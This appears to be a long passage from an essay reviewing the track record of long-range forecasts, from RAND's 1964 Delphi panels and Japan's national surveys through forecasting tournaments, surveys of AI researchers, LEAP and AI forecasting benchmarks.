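The best-known early study is Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). They ran six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Of the roughly 150 people they approached, 82 answered at least one questionnaire, and 42 of those were RAND staff or consultants. A typical panel returned 14 or 15 forms per round. Panel members replied in writing instead of debating face to face, because Gordon and Helmer wanted to limit the effects of persuasive talkers, reluctance to back down in public, and pressure to agree with the majority.

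The science panel answered four questionnaires, about two months apart. In the first, the organisers asked for inventions and breakthroughs that were urgently needed and feasible within 50 years, and reduced the replies to 49 items. In the second, each member divided each item's probability among periods running past 2013. From this the organisers worked out the year by which that member thought the item had an even chance of happening. They then took the median, or middle answer, and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers.

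In the third round, the organisers announced that ten items already showed reasonable agreement and invited objections. They also asked again about 17 of the other 39 items, and asked anyone whose date fell far from the group's to explain why. In the fourth round, they sent the panel the majority view with the minority's reasons and asked for new dates. The table shows the answers for two items through the process. Each cell gives the median year, with the range of the middle half of the answers in brackets.

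| Item | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting some hereditary defects by altering genes | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Drugs that change personality | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

The middle half of the answers on genes narrowed from a span of 51 years to 20, and on drugs from 66 years to 20. The median for drugs also moved 67 years earlier within a few months, though no discovery about such drugs explains the change. Between rounds, the organisers had reworded the drug item to refer to widespread and socially accepted use, and the panel's membership had changed. Gordon and Helmer conjectured that the sharper wording had narrowed the range, but they were even less sure what had moved the median.

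### Why convergence is not accuracy

Experts on a Delphi panel can move closer together after learning what the others think, even if nobody has learned anything new about the technology. Suppose five experts say that an invention will arrive in 2030, 2035, 2040, 2055 and 2070. The organiser tells them that the median is 2040, and in the next round they say 2036, 2038, 2040, 2045 and 2050. The median stays the same, but the range shrinks from 40 years to 14. If the invention arrives in 2060, only the first range includes the right year.

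Another round can help if the members who know least are the ones who change their answers, or if someone's written reason contains a fact the others had missed. But it can also bring back the pressure to agree with the majority that anonymity was supposed to reduce, because the organiser shows every member the majority's number. Both effects narrow the range of answers, so a narrower range doesn't show which one occurred.

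Researchers have used Japan's national survey, the longest-running Delphi programme, to measure the effect of repeating a question. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, found that the median date moved for about 20% of topics, usually to a date two or three years later. For about half of the topics, the range of answers narrowed to around five years. The dates moved most for topics about society adopting a technology and for those expected far in the future. Experts have the least evidence on these topics, so the group's summary probably influenced their answers most.

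Some people value Delphi panels for reasons other than accuracy. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) argues that a forecast can succeed without being accurate. Gordon and Helmer did not claim that their predictions were reliable, and hoped mainly to reduce the chance of surprise. That is a fair defence if planners want a list of possibilities, but the panels also published dates, which people can check.

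### How the 1964 predictions turned out

Half a century later, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy paid for a check of the RAND predictions and those in 15 other documents. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) reports the results. Researchers at Bryce Space and Technology, the consultancy where Mullins worked, looked up whether and when each event had happened, usually in at least two sources, and a senior analyst reviewed their judgments. They allowed each forecast a margin of 30% of its horizon on either side of the predicted date, so an event forecast in 1964 for 1984 could happen any time from 1978 to 1990.

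Of the 61 RAND forecasts that could be checked, 11 succeeded, or 18%. Mullins gives 16.4%, which is 10 out of 61. The same report gives that score for expert panels as a method, so someone may have confused the two figures.

Mullins estimated that random guessing would succeed 21% of the time. In this calculation, a guesser picks a horizon of 1 to 36 years for an event that could happen at any time within 59 years. The average horizon is 18.5 years, so the window for success averages about 12 years, or roughly a fifth of the 59 years. After Mullins removed the most extreme misses, the expert panels had 10 successes out of 58, or 17%.

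Mullins nevertheless concludes that every method, including expert panels, did better than guessing. The statistical test can't support this for the panels, because it could only have shown that a method was worse than guessing. But the guessing score of 21% is probably too high, because it assumes that every event eventually happens, and the RAND science panel considered telepathy and the control of gravity, which may never happen. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* calls the guessing models in this study and an earlier one unconvincing.

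The wording of the predictions made them hard to grade. One was that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't specify how accurate they had to be. Another was that the military would have a lightweight rocket weapon for soldiers by 1984, although American troops had carried bazookas since 1942. The researchers assumed they must have misunderstood that prediction.

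Only one of the two items in the table above can be settled. In 2000, the panel's median year, French doctors reported that they had restored the immune systems of infants with an inherited disorder by giving them a working gene, although some of the children later developed leukaemia. For the item on drugs, Valium was among the most prescribed medicines in the United States by the 1970s, but a scorer would have to decide whether a tranquilliser changes someone's personality.

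The war panel gave probabilities, which canvassings rarely ask for. Its median estimates were a 10% chance of another major war within ten years and a 25% chance within 25 years. The causes it considered, such as a surprise attack or the escalation of a minor war, suggest that it meant a war between the superpower blocs. No such war happened, so the forecasts have excellent Brier scores of 0.01 and 0.06. If Vietnam counted as a major war, the scores would be 0.81 and 0.56. Two forecasts are too few to show whether the panel had skill.

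Almost all of the panel thought unemployment from automation would be a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheaval. Many respondents to Pew and Elon's question on AI and jobs made similar predictions 50 years later.

Kreling's *Should we trust the oracle?* describes a Delphi forecast from 1969, after RAND's, that also turned out badly. Researchers later asked the contributors to review their own predictions. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many contributors were thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

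### Japan's national surveys

The Japanese government has run a large Delphi survey on science and technology every five years since 1969, according to Cuhls (2016). Experts estimate when hundreds of specific developments will be realised over the next 30 years. Germany repeated the fifth survey a year after Japan.

The programme also has its old topics rated as realised, partly realised or not realised. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), by the Japanese research institute IFENG, gives the ratings about 20 years after each of the first five surveys. The last column shows how many topics the experts had expected to be realised in the short term.

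| Survey | Year of rating | Realised | Partly realised | Not realised | Expected soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 24% |
| Second | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 32% |
| Third | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 27% |
| Fourth | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% | 13% |
| Fifth | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 2% |

The share of topics fully realised fell from 28% to 10%, but this may reflect changes in the topics rather than worse forecasting. The share that experts expected soon also fell, from 24% to 2%, so the later surveys had fewer easy topics. From the third survey onwards, more topics were about the spread of a technology through society, which depends on social conditions, and raters often marked these as partly realised.

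These figures show whether a development had happened, not whether it happened when the experts expected, so they are not hit rates. Some topics were not yet due after 20 years. The programme also produced the ratings itself. IFENG does not report how well guessing would have scored, but someone who answered "not fully realised within 20 years" to every topic would have been right on 72% to 90% of them.

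If partly realised topics earn half a point, the surveys score between 39% and 53%. The fifth survey scores 10%, 39% or 68%, depending on whether partly realised topics earn nothing, half a point or a full point.

### Eighteen scenarios about mental health

The most impressive long-run result comes from one of the smallest Delphi studies. In 1981, a panel considered 18 scenarios about the future of mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) had proved right. Rick Parente and Janet Anderson-Parente published the results in 2011. Kott and Perconti, who summarise them in their study of military forecasts, do not say who judged the outcomes.

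Coin flips would get nine of the 18 scenarios right on average, and 13 or more about 5% of the time, so the panel's 13 is probably better than luck, but only just. A harder test is to compare the panel with a forecast that none of the scenarios would happen. That forecast would have scored 14, beating the panel, if all five of the panel's mistakes were events it wrongly expected, but only 4 if all five were events it failed to expect. The total of 13 is not enough to tell which case is closer to the truth.

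### Experts compared with trends and models

The largest studies of published forecasts come from the same group as Mullins's. In 2011 the group graded about 300 technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense, and Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues reported the results in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). They found that only two of nine attributes, the method and the horizon, made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. According to Kott and Perconti, by the same 30% rule, forecasts up to ten years ahead were right 38% to 39% of the time, but those 11 or more years ahead were right only 14% of the time. Fye and colleagues excluded forecasts for more than 20 years ahead as outliers.

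For a 2012 follow-up, the group extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents. It considered 2,092 specific enough to assess and verified 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Six of the eight forecasting methods did significantly better than a random guess.

Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. Mullins's data on forecasts of ten years or more support only the conclusion about timing. The table omits two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

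| Method | Forecasts | Happened near the predicted date | Happened at any date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending numerical trends | 78 | 49% | 67% |
| Describing trends in words | 36 | 42% | 69% |
| Computer or mathematical models | 107 | 38% | 59% |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 31% | 50% |
| Expert panels | 58 | 17% | 33% |

The experts did worst at both. When their events did happen, the date was wrong by ten years on average, twice the error of the models. (Japan's experts, who typically agreed to within about five years after a second round, may have been too sure of themselves.)

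This doesn't prove that experts would lose to a trend line on the same questions. Nearly all of the expert forecasts come from the RAND study, which covered topics such as artificial life and chemical control of ageing, while many of the trend forecasts are United Nations projections of city populations. City populations are easier to forecast because most of the people who will live in those cities in 20 years have already been born. The closest the canvassings come to a fair test, with the same questions for both, is the comparison with "the trend continues", which did better than the majority of respondents on the predictions for 2014, 2020 and 2025.

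The effect of the horizon is also less certain than the 14% suggests. Mullins found success rates of 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for those 11 to 20 years ahead and 37% for longer ones, with no significant difference. The 37% for technology forecasts was no lower than the average for other subjects, so including population forecasts does not explain the gap. One reason may be that the 30% rule gives distant forecasts a wider window, which is 18 years for a 30-year forecast.

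### Which subjects are easier to forecast

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations that they called "very likely" before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight technologists and futurists grade the list, and they judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. If "very likely" means an 80% chance, about 80 should have come true, so Kahn and Wiener were much too confident. Mullins's researchers checked 32 predictions from the same book using the 30% rule and judged 12 (38%) successful.

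Accuracy varied widely between fields. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Albright suggested that forecasters of computing had a trend to follow, because its cost was already falling steadily in 1967 and its power rising. Fye and colleagues also found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate than others. The historian George Wise found a similar spread in 1976 when he sorted old forecasts into 18 areas of technology. According to *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, the share that proved right ranged from 18% for housing to 78% in the best area.

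Forecasters who grade themselves report higher accuracy. On his blog, AndyHinesight, the futurist Andy Hines puts his own and his colleagues' accuracy at about 67%, though he says he found rereading Albright sobering. In the same post, he repeats Ray Kurzweil's claim that 78% of his own predictions were exactly right, but the outside graders mentioned earlier put that share at about 30%.

The TechCast project, run by the management scholar William Halal, asks experts to predict the year when a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. Kott and Perconti report that at a ten-year horizon the average error was three years in one direction and one year in the other, and that expert opinion apparently decided when the 30% had been reached. This is much smaller than the ten-year error of the RAND experts. But the average includes only technologies that reached 30%, so it leaves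 out those that never will.

### Kott and Perconti's test of military forecasts

Of these studies, Kott and Perconti's found the highest overall accuracy. They took predictions about warfare in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, the writings of an Army planning project, and *The War in 2020*, a novel by the intelligence officer Ralph Peters. Combining predictions that appeared in more than one source left 81 statements.

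Ten senior scientists, all civilian employees of the US Army with doctorates, graded the statements independently. Each could skip subjects outside their expertise, so between four and ten people graded each statement, giving 637 grades in total. A technology earned full marks if, anywhere in the developed world, it had passed its final tests, was on sale, or was in use even experimentally. The graders could also award partial credit, from about 0.2 for "somewhat true" through 0.5 to about 0.8 for "mostly true". When the graders disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing grade rather than the average and gave more weight to graders who knew the field best.

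The average was 0.76. As in Albright's study, predictions about handling information did better than those about physical things.

| Subject | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensors and information gathering | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons fired at targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and aircraft | 0.66 |
| Weapons fired at visible targets | 0.50 |

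The 38 statements about information averaged 0.87 and the 43 about physical technology averaged 0.65, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. However, one of the physical scores partly reflects contradictions in the list. Among the nine statements about weapons fired at visible targets, one predicts an airborne laser able to destroy aircraft and another predicts no laser weapons on ground or air platforms. Another pair contradict each other about electromagnetic guns, so the nine statements could not all have come true.

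Several features of the study push the score up. Besides the vague statements, Kott and Perconti dropped whole works that gave no date or were too broad, including a 1992 assessment they considered prescient. Some of the remaining statements were safe. O'Hanlon expected satellites and aircraft such as JSTARS, a flying radar, to track enemy forces, and JSTARS had tracked Iraqi vehicles in 1991. Other safe forecasts were that drones would serve as scouts, as they had in the same war, and that tanks would be no lighter than in the 1990s. Nobody tested how well a rule such as "what exists now will still exist" would score on the same list, so it is impossible to say how much of the 0.76 reflects foresight.

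The timing of the grading probably had the opposite effect, making the score slightly too low. The study appeared in 2018, two years before the forecasts were due, so a technology that was missing then could still have arrived by 2020. However, a forecast that something would not exist, if graded correct in 2018, could also have turned out wrong.

Kott and Perconti also report two higher figures. They found that 81% of the statements were at least half true, and that 72 of the 81, or 89%, pointed to a line of research that had advanced and was still being funded. The second figure rests on a weak standard, since armies have funded laser weapons for decades without settling whether the early forecasts were right.

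### Why nobody can rank these percentages

The military forecasts' 76% and the RAND panels' 18% don't show that the military forecasts were better, because the studies differ in what was graded, who graded it and what counted as success. Kott and Perconti compare their result with the 14% in Fye and colleagues, but the same differences affect that comparison.

| Study | Graders | What counted as right | Result | Guessing |
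|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND panels, checked by Mullins | Consultancy researchers | Event within 30% of the horizon on either side of the date | 18% | About 21% |
| Japan's surveys, in IFENG | The survey programme | Topic fully realised within 20 years, whatever date the experts gave | 10–28% | Not calculated |
| Mental-health scenarios | Not named | Scenario happened, or did not, as predicted | 72% | 50% |
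| Kahn and Wiener's list, in Albright | Eight technologists and futurists | Innovation "good and timely" by 2000 | Under 50% | Not calculated |
| Military technology, in Kott and Perconti | Ten Army scientists | Technology existed by 2020, with partial credit | 76% | Not calculated |

Whether a prediction counts as correct can depend on the grading rule. Kott and Perconti credited the JSTARS prediction because the system existed by 2020, but the 30% rule counts an event that happens far too early as a miss. An American government report of 1980 predicted 6.35 billion people in 2000, when there were about 6.1 billion. A strict grader would mark that wrong, but it is right under the 30% rule because the world passed 6.35 billion in about 2003, well inside the window.

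Some statements were also harder to predict than others, and most old forecasts came with neither a stated confidence nor a baseline that would account for this. Open Philanthropy found no study of varied forecasts made ten or more years ahead that avoided all of these problems.

These figures also measure something different from a canvassing's hit rate. Kahn and Wiener chose innovations they believed in, so the share that came true measures their judgement. Pew and Elon wrote statements to provoke argument and expected people to reject some of them, so a respondent could be right by saying no. The respondents' score of about half the available points on the 2020 scenarios therefore measures how well they judged other people's claims. It can't be compared with the RAND panels' 18% or the military forecasts' 76%, because each group answered different questions.

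### What the American public expected in 1999

Public predictions offer a comparison for expert ones. In 1999, Pew asked a sample of American adults about life in the next half-century, and Axios' *Prognosticating in 1999* compares their answers with later events. About three-quarters expected a Black president by 2050, and the United States elected one in 2008. Sixty-four per cent expected a terrorist attack on the United States, two years before September 11, and 76% expected the Earth to get warmer, as it has.

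These successes overstate the public's accuracy, because a prediction for 2050 can come true early but can't be proved wrong until then. Eighty per cent expected a woman president, 79% a cure for AIDS and 57% space travel by ordinary people, all by 2050. Axios nevertheless writes that the space prediction "didn't quite pan out", although its opening sentence lists civilian space travel among the correct predictions. It also gives 2025 as the date for a cure for cancer, which 81% expected, but that may be a slip for 2050. If 2025 is correct, the largest majority in the article was wrong.

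Some of the correct answers were also easy. Terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 and a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, so another attack within 50 years was close to certain. Among the public, 64% agreed with that prediction. Five years later, about the same share of experts in the first Pew and Elon canvassing, 66%, accepted the far bolder statement about a devastating attack, so the level of agreement did not reflect how hard each prediction was to fulfil.

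## Forecasting tournaments and superforecasters

Delphi panels and futurists rarely gave probabilities with their forecasts, so graders could not tell a confident mistake from a cautious one. Forecasting tournaments require probabilities, and they have shown that some people are reliably better than others at predicting events up to about a year away. There is little evidence that this holds over longer periods. Even highly accurate forecasters gave low probabilities to several AI results that occurred within three years.

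### How a tournament works

To prevent disputes over the answer, the organisers give each question a deadline, a precise outcome and a source, as in "Will the central bank have raised its main interest rate by 30 June, according to its website?" Participants enter a probability and can change it until the question closes.

Many organisers score each day's standing forecast and average the results, which rewards people who change their minds early. Suppose a question runs for 100 days and the event happens. Someone who says 40% for 60 days and then 80% has an average Brier score of 0.23. Someone who makes the same change after 20 days scores 0.10, and lower scores are better.

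The organisers then combine the individual forecasts, often by taking the median. If five people say 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 90%, the median is 20%. If the event does not happen, the median scores 0.04, while the five individual scores average 0.19. If it does happen, the median scores 0.64 and the individual scores average 0.57. Taking the median limits the influence of outlying forecasts, including any that turn out to be right.

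### Expert Political Judgment

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, as Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* Tetlock began asking such people for probabilities, and by 2003 he had collected more than 82,000 from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

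A typical question offered three possible futures, such as a country's economy growing faster, more slowly or at the same rate as before. The experts did little better than giving each future a one-in-three chance, and worse than simple rules such as assuming recent trends would continue. About 15% of the events they called impossible happened, and more than a quarter of those they called certain did not. Specialists were hardly more accurate on their own subject than well-informed people from other fields.

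Tetlock also found that experts who explained everything through one big idea did worse than those who drew on many, especially on long-range questions in their own field. Experts whom the media often consulted tended to do worse than obscure ones. This may be a problem for canvassings, whose organisers have invited many people because of their prominence.

Most of the questions were about events one to five years ahead, and accuracy fell close to chance for forecasts about five years out. The Pew and Elon experts usually had to forecast ten years ahead.

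### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began a four-year tournament with about 500 questions on world affairs. Tetlock, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and their colleagues entered a team of volunteers, the Good Judgment Project. Its combined forecasts beat those of IARPA's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. IARPA then dropped the competing university teams.

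Several things contributed to this success. About an hour of training in probability improved people's accuracy by roughly 10%, and working in teams helped too. The researchers gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%, because an average of forecasts tends to be too cautious when each person has only part of the evidence.

The most accurate 2% of each year's forecasters were put together in teams and called superforecasters. If they had merely been lucky, they should have slipped back towards the average the following year, but about 70% stayed in the top group. Their forecasts 300 days ahead were more accurate than other participants' forecasts 100 days ahead.

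That is good evidence of skill, but most of the questions ran for between a month and a year. The project did not test whether the same people could predict what schools, hospitals or governments would look like a decade later. Tetlock has written that he knows of no evidence that anyone can forecast geopolitics or economics ten years out, beyond the obvious.

### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Tetlock, Christopher Karvetski and two colleagues published a rare test of long-range forecasts in 2023. They used forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which national borders would change within 5, 10 or 25 years. The researchers chose these subjects because both change slowly and rarely, which gave the experts a reasonable chance of being right.

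Specialists forecast more accurately than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also declined faster with time on borders. One possible reason is that a nuclear programme takes years to build and leaves traces that a specialist can follow, whereas a border can move after a sudden collapse like the Soviet Union's.

So expertise can improve forecasts made decades ahead on some subjects. But the study covers two subjects, both chosen for their stability, and the spread of a new technology is usually much less stable than a national border.

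### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran a tournament from June to October 2022 on threats such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while other accounts reverse the two numbers.

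Participants worked through four stages over four months, forecasting and then trying to persuade one another. The institute paid for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The questions ranged from events due in 2024 to the risk of human extinction by 2100.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the results for the 38 of 172 questions that had an answer by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than a sample of the educated public, whose typical member would have ranked at about the third percentile of the tournament.

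Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the current trend continues". Those rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants were. There is weak evidence that it beat "no change", but it did not beat "the current trend continues".

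#### Too low on AI, too high on climate technology

The largest errors on AI were all in the same direction. Three of the four measures below test language models on mathematics problems (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and questions about long texts (QuALITY). The fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

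| Result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the olympiad question is scored as a yes-or-no forecast, the superforecasters get a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts get 0.84. A single underestimate of how fast language models would improve could explain all four surprises, so they don't amount to four independent mistakes. The forecasters' deadline was also 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

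Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

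The experts were therefore closer on AI and further off on climate. They expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their better AI forecasts may reflect general optimism about technology more than special insight. The errors resemble those in the 2014 canvassing, in which people who expected rapid change predicted what AI could do more accurately than they predicted changes that needed many organisations to invest.

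#### Long-run risks

The longest-range questions will not have answers for decades. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe, the figures were 20% and 9%.

Participants who did well on the 38 short-run questions gave much the same range of long-run risks as those who did badly, so short-run accuracy can't settle who is right. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in four months of paid argument, neither side materially changed the other's views. It also reports that people who worried most about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. The paper suggests that people look for confirming evidence when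 nobody will soon be able to prove them wrong. If so, having to give a probability disciplines forecasters less when the answer is 80 years away.

Attrition may also have affected the results. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the remaining experts may have been unusually willing to consider unorthodox ideas. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members are concerned about extinction risks. As in a canvassing, the result depends partly on whom the organisers reached.

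### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts leads the best-known series of surveys of AI researchers about their own field. Her team contacts people who have published at leading conferences. In 2016, 352 replied, about one in five of those contacted. In 2023, 2,778 replied, at a somewhat lower rate. Each survey is a one-off questionnaire with no scoring, but respondents give probabilities and dates.

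Survey respondents estimate when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median date for a 50% chance of this moved from 2061 in the first survey, in 2016, to 2047 in the 2023 survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the question of whether researchers had learned from recent progress or were following an old habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. That habit could explain the 2023 forecast, which was 24 years away, but not the 2016 forecast, which was 45 years away.

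The answers also depend heavily on wording. In 2016 the researchers gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at all tasks within 45 years, and a 50% chance of automating all jobs within about 120 years. Jobs are made of tasks, so a 75-year gap is hard to justify, even allowing for slow adoption. The 2023 survey produced a similar gap.

Shorter-range forecasts are easier to check. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the 2016 survey's forecasts for 32 milestones with events up to 2023 and concludes that, overall, the researchers had the pace "just right". Some milestones came earlier than they expected and others later. They expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, and it could do so in 2022. They also expected it to beat people at the video game Angry Birds and at folding laundry by about 2022, but it had done neither by 2023.

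The 2016 survey's forecasts look slower now than they did in 2023. The researchers surveyed expected AI to take decades to prove theorems worthy of leading mathematics journals, but AI systems were producing such proofs in 2026.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) questions the same people every month to track whether their forecasts improve. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) introduced it in November 2025 with 339 experts, including leading computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

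The experts explain their forecasts in writing. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, and the first three surveys produced hundreds of thousands of words of explanation. For many quantities, they also give low, middle and high estimates to show how unsure they are. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts.

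Even careful organisers can mistake a forecast share of votes for a probability. The panel's report first stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The question had asked what percentage of panel members would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. An expert who was certain that progress would not be rapid could still answer 23% if they expected that share of the panel to disagree. The institute changed the wording after critics pointed this out, according to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

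#### Early forecasts against events

Most of the panel's questions are about 2030 or 2040, but events have already overtaken or nearly overtaken several forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the coding result. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the result on long software tasks, which uses a measure by METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

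| Question | Forecasts made | Median expert | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming, in 2026 | Nov–Dec 2025 | 14%, rising to 33% by the end of 2030 | A model scored 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest software task, in hours of expert work, that AI completes with 80% success by the end of 2026 | Apr–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
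| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 | Aug–Sept 2025 | 10% | AI-assisted proof in November 2026 |

The coding forecast was badly wrong, since a score that the median expert expected in five years arrived almost at once. However, the test had only 15 problems, according to a reader's comment on the institute's post, so 33% means five correct answers. The earlier leading models had solved one each, and three between them. The best model made a real advance, but one or two lucky answers could have changed its score considerably.

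These cases all settled early, which is more likely when progress is fast. A forecast of a high score by 2030 can prove too cautious in 2026 but cannot prove too bold until 2030. The list therefore leans towards underestimates, although the olympiad and benchmark results of 2022, which had fixed dates, also showed underestimates.

The panel has since come to expect a larger overall impact from AI. Among the experts and superforecasters who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' views shifted more. The superforecasters, who were the more cautious group in the 2022 tournament, now expect some developments sooner than the experts do. Their median date for AI completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success is 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts.

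#### The Riemann hypothesis

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Only one had been solved when LEAP surveyed experts for *Wave 2* (2025). The median expert put the chance of AI solving one, or substantially helping to solve one, at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50%, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

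In November 2026 mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with the help of Anthropic's Claude. If the question therefore resolves as "yes", the median forecasts have Brier scores of 0.81 for 2027, 0.64 for 2030 and 0.16 for 2040. The 2027 forecast scored worse than a forecast of 50% would have, though one event does not prove that 10% was unreasonable. The experts who gave high probabilities also had better arguments than most of those who gave low ones.

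Respondents who gave low figures often cited the past record of one problem solved in 25 years. Some thought AI needed an entirely new design, and one wrote that current AI could not do "this sort of creative mathematical work at all". Those who gave high figures pointed to AI's rapid gains on mathematics tests and argued that mathematics suits AI because a computer can check the answer. Others relied on a statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive that his company was close to solving a particular problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes, which concerns the flow of fluids. They were right to expect a result soon, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was unrelated to that project.

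The answer is open to dispute. According to a panel member, the rules required a contribution that was "likely not producible without AI". AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of AI news, relays a report that other mathematicians released a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis on the same day, without using AI. That proof would also cover the original hypothesis, so a strict grader could argue that people would have proved it without AI. Some respondents also assumed that the prize itself had to be awarded. The Clay institute waits at least two years after publication to award it, so on that reading the 2027 forecast would be right.

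A stricter question on the forecasting platform Metaculus, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), requires AI to work alone and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. A proof by people working with Claude does not meet those terms, though it can settle the similar-sounding but looser question.

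Forecasters who answered much later also missed it. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), leading human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. Alexander calls AI "a forecasting anomaly" because methods that work well elsewhere have repeatedly underestimated its progress. Some specialists he consulted doubted that there was an anomaly.

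### Do AI systems now match superforecasters?

AI systems can enter tournaments too, and by late 2026 the best were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on short-range questions with clear outcomes. Two large comparisons support this, though they differ on whether people still have a slight lead.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores AI systems on questions whose answers are not yet known. Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and others from templates that a program fills with data such as share prices or economic statistics. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from the start-up Cassi AI, Google DeepMind and xAI were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster median. Cassi's system was the first AI system to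 rank above that median on market questions.

This came sooner than most people had expected. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute had projected parity for November 2026. In LEAP's fifth survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033, though matching people is easier than beating them.

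Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the platform, with a team of the ten best AI bots on the same questions at about the same time. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the forecasters'. A score of 0 is a tie, and a score of −20 means the bots typically gave the true outcome a probability about 18% lower than the forecasters did. The results are from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

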